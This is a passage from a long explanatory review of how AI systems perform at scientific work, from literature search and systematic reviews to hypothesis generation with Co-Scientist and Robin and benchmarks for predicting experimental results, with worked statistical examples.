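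ContraCrow was also tested on a set of claims, half of which were deliberately false. It was 73% accurate and wrongly flagged only 7% of the true claims, which implies that it missed nearly half of the false ones. If its false-alarm rate was the same in the real papers, where it flagged 6.85% of all claims, false alarms alone could have produced nearly all of its findings. The experts' 70% agreement suggests that the real rate was lower, but the explanations may have inflated that agreement.

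ContraCrow did better at recognising that nobody had studied something, which scientists often need to know before they start a project. Given 42 claims that, to the developers' knowledge, no one had ever reported on, it answered that there was no evidence in 98% of cases.

### OpenScholar and newer tests

OpenScholar's developers tested it on questions that require information from several papers. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers answered 108 such questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine without help from language models, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen scientists then compared these answers with AI-generated ones. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the human one 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model trained for the task. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without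 the search system only 32% of the time.

The underlying model was the same, so the gain from 32% to 70% came from the scaffold. OpenScholar's answers were better mainly in coverage, as expected from a system that can search millions of papers in moments. The hour the experts spent is a fair baseline for a quick briefing, but a specialist writing a review article would take much longer and probably produce something better.

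The work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Ai2's announcement, *Now in Nature* (2026), describes two successors: the report generator in Ai2's research assistant Asta, and DR Tulu, which searches in several rounds and writes longer reports.

By 2026, finding a fact in a paper was clearly a particular strength of models with the right tools. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for several open models on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks that includes LitQA2. All the models scored below the human experts on every task except LitQA2, where access to PaperQA2 improved their scores dramatically. The set-up favoured the models because PaperQA2's collection already contained every paper needed to answer the questions.

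*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) made the same kinds of task more realistic. Models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and often had to find the source themselves. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the original benchmark, depending on the model and the task. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which their developers have since replaced.

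Each of the test's questions about a figure or table came in three versions. The model received the image alone, the whole paper, or only the question, in which case it had to find the paper first. Models were very good at reading the image alone but got worse with each added step. Supplementary files were harder than the main text even with web search, probably because they come in so many formats, and specialised scientific databases were among the hardest sources. Much biological evidence is in those files and databases, so a system can be superhuman at searching articles and still miss much of what biologists have published.

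### Automated systematic reviews

In a systematic review, the reviewers have to apply the same criteria to every study and record the reason for each exclusion. ReviewPilot, which Xue and colleagues released in October 2026, divides the work among several agents. One designs the search, another turns the reviewers' criteria into instructions, and others screen the papers and extract data. The screening agent gives each paper one of five ratings, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and keeps uncertain cases for full-text review.

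Xue and colleagues tested it on expert reviews of the epidemiology of dangerous pathogens. The screening test used 5,614 titles and abstracts, of which the experts had included 854. In the extraction test, the system had to find details such as routes of transmission in 178 papers. With three recent models, the best F1 scores were 0.776 for screening and 0.788 for extraction. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of the correct items that a system finds) and has a maximum of 1. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the developers had used scores on the same material to refine the system.

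The screening score is an average of two F1 scores, one for included papers and one for excluded papers, and this hides the error that reviewers fear most. Take two invented systems with the same 5,614 records:

| | Relevant studies missed | Irrelevant papers kept | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 171 | 476 | 0.80 |
| System B | 43 | 952 | 0.75 |

System A has the better score but misses four times as many relevant studies. Most reviewers would choose System B, because a missed study can change the conclusion, while an irrelevant paper takes someone a few minutes to rule out.

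A more direct measure is the share of relevant studies that a search finds. *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials* uses the studies in published reviews as the reference and counts how many appear in a system's first 100 or 500 results. A system therefore gets no credit for finding a relevant study that the human reviewers missed.

The same limit applies to every test that treats expert reviews as the correct answer. Such a test can show that a system agrees with experts, but never that the system is better than them. For data extraction, *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall above 0.8 against human researchers in a digital-health review. Some of the remaining disagreements may well be human errors. In the user study of *SciDaSynth*, an extraction tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, people were about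 equally accurate with and without the tool, and below 90% on simple questions either way. A test of superhuman extraction would need independent experts to settle each disagreement, as the WikiCrow graders did for individual statements.

### Wrong citations

Language models without a search tool used to be very unreliable at citing sources. In 2024 experiments by Asai and colleagues, GPT-4o invented 78 to 90% of its citations when it answered scientific questions from memory. In February 2026, Ai2 still wrote that general-purpose systems often "cite irrelevant work or invent sources outright", but gave no rate. The 2024 figure is too old to apply to current models.

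Retrieval mostly replaces invented papers with real papers that don't support the claims they're cited for. This is an improvement, but the error is harder to spot because the reference exists and looks relevant. About 14% of the statements with citations in WikiCrow's 2024 articles had this problem. Roughly half of those errors were faulty reasoning from the source, and in most of the rest, another source in the article probably did support the statement.

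OpenScholar's results on computer-science questions left much room for improvement in 2024. Its developers scored citations out of 100, based on whether each claim had a supporting citation and whether each citation was necessary. GPT-4o scored 0.1 from memory, 31.1 with simple retrieval and 39.5 with the full OpenScholar system. The smaller specialised model scored 47.9.

ReviewPilot asks its model for a verbatim quotation to support each value, then searches the paper for it. If it finds the quotation, it marks the value as "verified". Xue and colleagues explain that this label confirms only that the quotation appears in the paper, not that it supports the value. A user in a hurry could easily assume that the label confirms both.

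### Judging the quality of evidence

Breadth and speed are of little use if a system relies on weak studies. A small trial with no control group can be as relevant to a question as a large randomised one, so ranking by relevance will not separate them. OpenScholar adds citation counts to its relevance scores, and PaperQA2 gives its model each paper's citation count and journal. These are rough signs of quality at best, because a famous study with a serious flaw will still have many citations, some of them from papers that criticise it.

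*Medea*, an agent for drug discovery, takes the more sensible approach of scoring each paper for study type as well as relevance before it writes a report. But study type is only part of quality, since even a randomised trial can lose half its patients or measure the wrong outcome.

Laurent and colleagues tested this ability in LABBench2 by asking models to explain why studies that experts had excluded from 100 systematic reviews were unsuitable for the research question. The test doesn't supply a checklist, so the model has to find the decisive flaw itself. But the question reveals that experts rejected the study, while a working reviewer has to notice the flaw among hundreds of acceptable papers without that hint. It is therefore still unclear how often current systems rely too heavily on weak studies, and evidence on this is needed to support a claim of superhuman synthesis.

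Better reading can't recover results that nobody published. Suppose forty teams test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. About two will find one. If those two publish but only four of the other thirty-eight do, a third of the published trials will report a benefit that doesn't exist. A system that reads all six papers perfectly will be as misled as a careful person. Human reviewers can look for registered trials with no reported results and write to the investigators. A system with an email account could do the same, but it would still depend on the investigators replying.

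### Linking fields that do not read each other

A system that was superhuman at this stage alone could still make some kinds of discovery. King recounts the classic case, in which Don Swanson connected two separate bodies of research in 1986. One contained evidence that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that blood is often unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers narrow in the cold. No publication had linked fish oil to Raynaud's, and Swanson proposed that it might help. This method, called literature-based discovery, requires reading both fields but no new data.

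Machines can compare more papers than people can, but even they can't compare every pair. OpenScholar's 45 million papers form about a quadrillion pairs, and a system that checked a million pairs a second would need more than thirty years. One alternative is to build a graph in which the points are concepts, such as diseases and substances, and the lines are published relations between them. The software then predicts which missing lines should exist. *SMARTEN* mentions an application of this method to Alzheimer's disease.

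Such a graph can produce far more plausible links than anyone could test. Most will be trivial or false, so someone has to choose the few worth testing. Swanson's argument made fish oil reasonable to try, but only a trial with patients could show whether it worked.

ContraCrow, which looks for contradictions between papers, found a 2010 study in which colorectal cancer patients lived longer if their tumours had more of a protein called LEF1. A 2011 study, also of tumour tissue, found the opposite, as did several later studies. A literature system can report this conflict and list the papers on each side, but someone would need the original data or tissue samples to find out why the 2010 result was different.

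## Generating and ranking hypotheses

Before anyone can test an explanation for why the LEF1 studies disagree, someone has to suggest one. A language model can write a hundred possible explanations before a scientist has finished the first, but telling which ones deserve a test is much harder. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that attempt both to generate hypotheses and to rank them: Google's Co-Scientist, and Robin from FutureHouse, the non-profit behind PaperQA2.

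### How Co-Scientist ranks its own ideas

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) describes a group of agents that all run on Gemini 2.0, a Google model now several generations old, but have different instructions and tools. A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints, such as which laboratory techniques are available.

The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It either builds on papers it finds on the web or writes an imaginary debate between experts and keeps the resulting idea.

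The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first discards ideas with obvious flaws, without using search. It then compares the remaining ideas with the literature in a fuller review. In another kind of review, it breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately. If any are false, it judges whether the hypothesis could still hold without them.

The Ranking agent then runs a tournament. It takes two hypotheses at a time, writes a debate about their merits and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the system chess players use, and starts at 1,200. In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis with rating A should beat one with rating B in this share of matches:

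1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about 76% of the time.

The Evolution agent writes new versions of the top-ranked hypotheses. It may combine two ideas, simplify one or fill a gap in its reasoning. The new versions compete against the originals in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea. Another agent groups similar hypotheses to remove duplicates. A Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to every agent's instructions for the next round. The output can improve during a run even though the model's parameters don't change.

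The Elo ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose over the course of a run, on average across 203 research goals. These ratings reflect only how often Gemini picks a hypothesis over others. On 15 goals set by seven biomedical researchers, Co-Scientist's hypotheses ended up with higher ratings than the researchers' best guesses, again with Gemini as the judge.

The researchers themselves judged the output for 11 of these goals, without knowing which system had produced it. They compared Co-Scientist with three general AI models, but not with human ideas. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Its lead was small, since the average across four ranked systems is always 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say that evaluations this small can't support reliable conclusions.

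The loop also depends on how good the critic is. When the Reflection agent reviewed ideas that were already in print, it rated their novelty 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one, so search largely stopped it from mistaking published ideas for new ones. Judging correctness was harder. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the chance that the agent scored a correct answer above an incorrect one was about 65% with search, compared with 50% for guessing. A newer model would presumably do better, but with a critic this weak, a long tournament will refine many wrong ideas.

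### One hypothesis from prompt to cell culture

The best-documented case is a search for treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. In one part of the study, Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for a ranked list of existing compounds that nobody had tried against AML and that had no preclinical evidence. It received no experimental data or expert feedback while it worked.

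One of its suggestions was KIRA6, which blocks a protein called IRE1α. According to the output, other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in AML, though not with this compound, and the idea was moderately novel. Experts reviewed the list and chose KIRA6, nanvuranlat and leflunomide for laboratory testing.

The laboratory team tested KIRA6 on four AML cell lines and one control line. The usual measure is the IC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition, so a lower IC50 means a stronger effect.

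| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | AML | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | AML | 144 |
| TK6 | control, not AML | 180 |
| HL-60 | AML | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | AML | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KIRA6 was 18 times more potent against KG-1a than against the control, which suggests a dose that could kill one kind of leukaemia cell and spare other cells. But KIRA6 was barely more potent against NOMO-1 than against the control, and much less potent against the other two leukaemia lines. The researchers explain this by proposing that the compound may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, but that would need a separate test.

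The other two candidates had little effect on the AML cells the team tested them on. One success among three untried compounds doesn't show whether Co-Scientist improved the odds, because nobody tested compounds that oncologists had picked without the system, or compounds picked at random. Gottweis and colleagues also point out that many compounds kill cells in a dish and then fail in patients.

People chose the disease, wrote the goal, picked the candidates from the list, helped choose the cell lines and did the laboratory work. For the AML study, a clinician took less than an hour to write a prompt, and the final selection took about three hours. The scientists involved said the system did work that would otherwise have taken them days or weeks.

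Expert selection also mattered in another part of the study, where oncologists narrowed 30 top-ranked drugs to five, three of which inhibited AML cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated patients, and Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

In a separate test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, get into many different species of bacteria. They knew the answer but had not yet published it. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of various bacteria-infecting viruses. This is good evidence that the system can explain a puzzling observation, although the researchers had already found the puzzle and knew that it had an answer.

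### Robin and the return of laboratory results

Within a run, Co-Scientist revises its hypotheses in response to its own criticism and scientists' comments. Robin also updates its hypotheses by analysing data from new experiments. It combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data. Nature Asia reports that the published version used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both since replaced.

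FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Robin developed both the experimental strategy and the hypotheses. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, the strategy was to make a layer of cells behind the retina better at engulfing material, and Robin selected drugs that might do this. One of them, ripasudil, which doctors already use for other purposes, worked in cell culture. A second compound, KL001, was also a hit.

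Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to measure gene activity. Its analysis of the results showed that a gene called ABCA1 had become more active, which gave the researchers a possible mechanism and a new drug target to investigate. The data-analysis agent analyzed the data several times independently and reported a consensus. Clinical Laboratory International notes that human analysts who worked on the same raw data confirmed its conclusions.

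People still carried out the experiments. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), calls the approach "semi-autonomous", and King names the lack of a fully automated physical loop as a main limitation of both systems. Neither the eye-disease study nor the leukaemia study included a list of candidates from human experts working alone for comparison.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

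To compare a system's typical idea with a person's, someone has to collect many ideas from both and judge them blind, because a few laboratory successes don't show what is typical. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, to write a research idea. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Then 79 reviewers from the field scored the proposals without knowing where they came from. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

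This looked like an early superhuman result, but only in how novel the ideas seemed to readers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either a person or the model. Each recruit spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which experts reviewed blind.

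Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of the measures. This is probably partly because a proposed method can be exciting on paper even if it doesn't work, and the finished project shows whether it does.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so neither study gives much evidence about how good today's models are at generating ideas. But the fall in scores still matters for ranking ideas before testing them, because if expert reviewers can overrate a model's proposals this much, a tournament judged by a language model may well overrate them too.

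### Twenty-five models and seventy-three researchers

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, September 2026) is a newer comparison of 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars. It scores predictions against data, so it depends less on reviewers' impressions.

Li and colleagues studied academic writing about inequality. They recorded whether each paper's title and abstract discussed racial or gender inequality, then used a machine-learning procedure to find which features of a paper best predicted this. The features included the estimated share of women among the authors and whether the paper appeared in a social science journal.

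Before they saw the results, the people and the models had to predict which features mattered most and in which direction (the main effects), and which of the 78 possible pairs of features mattered in combination (the interactions). They also had to write a theory to explain their predictions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the machine-learning result, 0 means no agreement on direction, and −1 means complete opposition.

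| Task | Average person | Average model | People pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, main effects | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, main effects | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, interactions | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, interactions | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the models did significantly better than the human participants on gender main effects and on race interactions, where their average score was about three times the human average. There was no real difference on race main effects, and both groups did no better than chance on gender interactions. The comparison also depends on which humans serve as the baseline. The 13 senior researchers averaged 0.205 on race interactions, and with so few people, the gap between them and the models falls just short of statistical significance. The 17 participants who had published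 on the topic scored 0.118 on gender interactions, which is low but was the only sign of skill from any group on that task.

Humans overtook models on race main effects when each group's predictions were pooled, scoring 0.584 against 0.475, a significant difference. The pooled human lead on gender main effects and the pooled model lead on race interactions could both be due to chance. The human advantage on main effects also held when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size, so the larger number of people does not explain it.

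The reason is that people's mistakes differed more. Suppose that n predictions have errors with the same variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding predictions shrinks the second term but not the first. With 25 predictions and a correlation of 0.5, pooling cuts the variance to 52% of its original value, about what two independent predictions would achieve. With a correlation of 0.1, pooling cuts it to under 14%, about what seven would achieve. These correlations are invented, but by the measures Li and colleagues used, the human predictions were on average 86% more diverse than the models'.

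Diversity doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the strongest predictors of whether it discussed racial inequality, but only 18 of the 98 participants picked it. Both people and models expected authors' race to predict whether they wrote about race, and their gender to predict whether they wrote about gender.

The models' theories were also more elaborate. Before seeing the results, a typical model drew a diagram with about seven causal paths and five unobserved variables, while a typical person drew five paths and two such variables. The models' written explanations were two to three times as long as people's. Two senior academics rated a sample of the theories blind and preferred the models' theories, as did a language model that rated all of them.

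Across the participants, theories with more causal paths or more words earned higher ratings but did not produce more accurate predictions. Li and colleagues call this complexity partly ornamental. Co-Scientist could be vulnerable to the same bias, since one of its agents revises ideas by adding detail and another, running on the same model, judges whether the revision is better.

After seeing the results, both people and models could revise their explanations. The models changed theirs 42% more than people did, by a measure of change in meaning. However, the models changed their explanations about as much when their predictions had been good as when they had been bad, while people made larger changes when they had been more wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may simply have written a new explanation from a longer prompt rather than learned from the experiment.

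The benchmark has serious limits. It consists of correlations in one collection of papers, and a theory could be right about causes but fail to predict those correlations. Li and colleagues fixed the list of features in advance and required answers in a set format. This may suit language models better than people, whose best idea might have been a feature that wasn't on the list. Participants were not paid for accuracy and spent under three hours on average on the whole survey. The study covers one topic in social science, and Li and colleagues describe it as a single case.

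### What SciAidanBench counts

If models tend to make the same mistakes, combining them should help less than combining people. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how well combining models works. It tested 30 versions of 19 models on a new benchmark, SciAidanBench. The benchmark has 155 open-ended questions, such as how to deliver gene-editing machinery into specific types of cell, and covers six sciences.

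For each question, a model proposes one idea after another and is shown those it has already given. The run ends when an idea is too similar to an earlier one or fails to answer the question coherently. The score is the average number of valid ideas. The bar for a valid idea is low. It needs a coherence score of at least 15 out of 100 from another language model and a novelty score of at least 0.15, where 1 means entirely new. The benchmark has no human baseline and does not check whether the ideas would work.

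Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 18 ideas per question, or 31 to 35 when it could reason at length before answering. GPT-4o produced about 10. The strongest models had dozens of ideas on some questions and very few on others, so their higher averages came largely from occasional high counts. Their results also varied by field. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed-matter physics and weaker in nanoscience, while the best version of Claude was strongest in neuroscience. Developers have replaced all these models, but the unevenness may well persist.

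Mathur and colleagues tried several ways to combine models:

- The Router sends each question to the model with the best score in that field. It matched or beat the best single model in every field. But Mathur and colleagues picked the specialists using the same questions on which they then tested the Router, so it could hardly have done worse.
- In the Top-5 set-up, five strong models take turns to add an idea to a shared list. This beat every single model.
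- When the five models each had to come from a different company, the group did worse than the best single model. Its weaker members probably ended the lists early, since one bad idea stops a run.
- In the best set-up, all five models propose an idea at every step and another model picks one. This produces five ideas for each one kept, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

Combining models can therefore help, as long as they are all good. The benchmark provides less evidence about whether different models have different ideas, because it compares each new idea only with earlier ones on the same list, so two models could each score 30 with the same 30 ideas.

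### Many ideas and few different ones

Li and colleagues compared ideas between models by converting each explanation into numbers that represent its meaning and looking for clusters. Between 92% and 100% of the models' explanations fell into a dense central cluster, compared with 10% to 32% of the human ones. On average, the human explanations were also more than twice as far from one another as the explanations from different models were. Most of the outliers were probably wrong, though.

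A single model also repeats itself. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had their agent generate 4,000 ideas per topic, a superhuman number, but only about 200 (5%) were left after they removed near-duplicates.

A laboratory looking for something that works can have a much better chance with ideas based on many mechanisms than with the same number of ideas based on a few. If each possible mechanism for a disease independently has a 2% chance of being the right one to target, and ideas based on the same mechanism succeed or fail together, a hundred ideas based on a hundred mechanisms have an 87% chance of including a success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A hundred ideas based on five mechanisms have a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵). A reviewer who reads one idea at a time may not notice the difference between the two lists.

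Co-Scientist groups similar hypotheses, which deals with the most obvious repetition, and its Evolution agent has instructions to move away from existing ideas. But grouping can only remove duplicates from what the model has proposed, and a mechanism the model never proposes won't enter the tournament. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that such systems might make research directions more alike. Mathur and colleagues suggest adding an unrelated finding from another science to the prompt, which might produce an unexpected analogy. Li and colleagues suggest teams of several people and one strong model. Neither group has tested its suggestion.

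Diversity matters less where a problem has one easily recognised right answer. If a program can check every proposed solution, duplicates waste only computing time. In the leukaemia study, by contrast, every check meant growing cells, and the experts chose three compounds. A laboratory that tests three compounds picked at random from a list has the same chance of success whether the list has thirty entries or three thousand, if the average quality is the same. The longer list is better only if the ranking puts its best entries at the top.

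## Designing experiments and predicting their results

The result of a good experiment depends heavily on which hypothesis is true. If two explanations for the conflicting LEF1 studies predict the same pattern in a tumour sample, examining more samples, however carefully, won't show which explanation is right.

### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty about a list of hypotheses is entropy, in bits:

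H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy H before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

If two hypotheses are equally likely and a test favours the right one 90% of the time, either result leaves one hypothesis with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. Entropy falls from 1 bit to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so the test yields about 0.53 bits. A test that is right 60% of the time yields only about 0.03 bits.

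The worse test can be the better choice if it is much cheaper. If the better test costs £1,000 and the worse one £20, the worse one yields nearly three times as much information per pound. A laboratory could run it 49 times for £980 and accept the majority result, which would be right about 92% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent, which they would not be if one contaminated reagent caused them all.

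Ross King's group at Aberystwyth in Wales built cost into the Robot Scientist, a machine that chooses and runs its own experiments on yeast. Its rule, as given in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, minimises the expected cost (EC) of getting from a set of hypotheses M down to one:

EC(M) = minₑ [ Cₑ + P(e) · EC(M₊) + (1 − P(e)) · EC(M₋) ]

Cₑ is the cost of experiment e and P(e) is the chance of a positive result. M₊ and M₋ are the hypotheses that remain after a positive and a negative result. When only one hypothesis is left, EC is zero.

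Suppose four genes are equally likely to be the one that makes a certain enzyme. One experiment costs 190 and splits the genes into two pairs. Several others cost 10 each and test a single gene. Starting with the expensive experiment costs 200 in total, including 10 to decide between the remaining two genes. Testing one gene at a time takes 2.25 experiments on average and costs 22.5. The rule therefore selects a cheap experiment first, even though the expensive one yields more information (1 bit against 0.81).

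The price gap in the invented example is realistic. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists nine compounds that the robot could feed to yeast, with relative costs from 10 to 9,375. The robot had to rediscover what eight yeast genes do. The team limited it to single compounds and pairs, which left 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five well-chosen rounds, or ten days, would be enough for most of the genes. The team compared its rule for choosing experiments with choosing at random and with always choosing the cheapest experiment. According to Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work*, the robot performed as well as graduate students and spent less money.

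### AlphaFold and other substitutes for experiments

An experiment with a predictable result yields little information, so a reliable predictor can save a laboratory from running it. The best-known case is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence. Determining the structure in a laboratory often involves growing crystals of the protein, and *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of growing conditions can determine whether the work leads to months of productive research or a dead end.

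King credits AlphaFold with atomic accuracy, meaning its errors can be as small as an atom. AlphaFold's public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts how several molecules fit together, such as a protein with a strand of DNA or a small drug-like compound.

In the leukaemia study, even a perfect model of KIRA6 attached to its target would have shown only how the two fit, not why the compound was 175 times more potent against one leukaemia line than another. AlphaFold also doesn't predict whether blocking a protein will help a patient. It doesn't learn from later experiments unless someone retrains it, so it will repeat a prediction that a laboratory has already shown to be wrong.

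Similar predictors exist for the weather, the properties of materials and quantum chemistry. Each depends on a large collection of measurements of one kind. No such collection exists for most experiments, so researchers have tried language models, which are trained on published results from nearly every field.

### Neuroscience and social science

BrainBench was an early test of whether language models can predict experimental results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes how neuroscientists rewrote 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* to give each study a different outcome. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract from each pair, so guessing would score 50%. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4% and the models averaged 81.4%. The human average rose slightly, to 66.2%, when Luo and colleagues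 counted only the answers from those who rated their own expertise highest.

Luo and colleagues computed the probability each model assigned to the two texts and counted the more probable one as its choice. To check for leaked answers, they tested whether the models had memorised the abstracts and found no sign that they had, although the same test did suggest memorisation of the Gettysburg Address. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, which were less likely to have been available as drafts during training.

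BrainBench asks models and human experts to choose which of two finished abstracts reports the true result. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods as well. But a neuroscientist planning a study has no finished abstracts to choose between. BrainBench therefore shows that models can recognise a plausible result better than experts can, which is easier than predicting one.

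*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* tested GPT-4's numerical predictions on 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The researchers had GPT-4 answer each version of a survey as a representative sample of Americans, then compared its answers between versions to predict the effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and measured effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, which is good evidence that the results had not leaked into that data.

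The same predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error, since predictions that are all exactly double the true effects still have a correlation of 1 with them. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants, so a researcher who trusted the predicted size could run a study that was much too small.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

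SciPredict is a harder test, for which Sehwag and colleagues had specialists write 405 questions about the results of laboratory studies. About 40% are multiple choice, and the rest require a number or a short explanation. All the studies appeared after March 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the models had no web search.

The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts answering questions in their own specialities scored about 20%. All these scores are low. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, and got everything else wrong would score 10 to 13%. The best models tested included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models may do better.

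Experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Each expert rated how feasible it was to predict a result without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models also gave ratings, but their accuracy stayed around 20% regardless of the rating.

An expert with 20% accuracy overall can therefore still save a laboratory some work, because the lab can skip the experiments whose results the expert considers obvious. A model with the same accuracy but uninformative ratings can't be used this way. However, the models were also more accurate on the questions that people rated as predictable, so a laboratory could have its scientists decide which questions to put to the model.

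Unlike SciPredict, BrainBench found that models were right more often when they were more confident, as measured by the gap in probability between the two abstracts. The results may differ because SciPredict asked models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. A model's internal probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence does not.

Giving the models relevant facts selected by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, even when they already knew most of those facts. Most models did worse when they wrote their own background notes first. They had the knowledge but couldn't pick out what was relevant to the experiment.

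### AI research

Predictions are especially useful in AI research, where a single training run can be slow and expensive. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing methods from conference papers had performed better. Off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for searching older papers was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

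They compared it with 25 experts on a harder set of 45 pairs about language models:

| Predictor | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |

The system clearly beat the majority vote but got only two more pairs right than the best experts. That second comparison favors the experts, though, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones by their scores on these same pairs. With so few pairs, either gap could easily be several points larger or smaller on another set.

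Wen and colleagues checked thoroughly that the system was not relying on results it had already seen. In each test pair, at least one method came out after the model's training cutoff, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, which it could not have seen. They also tested whether superficial cues affected its predictions. For example, adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing method did not lead the system to choose it.

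Training seems to matter more than general ability for predicting research results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past results could match or beat frontier models, though only for research on language. A developer can deliberately create this spike in capability without making the model better at anything else.

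In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested five newer models that had no such training (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026). AI models proposed and then implemented 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning contests, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Of these changes, 269 produced usable results. For each change, the five tested models received the existing program, its score and the new code, and predicted the new score.

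| Model | R² | Direction right | Share of best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common, and the last column is its square root. Bansal and colleagues show that, if scores follow a normal distribution, the square root is the fraction of the best idea's gain that a laboratory can expect if it tests only the idea the model ranks highest, with both gains measured from the average idea. So a laboratory that used Opus 5.5 to choose one idea from a long list could get, on average, 70% of the benefit of testing them all. If improvements and failures are equally common, predicting the direction correctly 82% of the time gives about 0.32 bits of information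 per prediction, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a training run.

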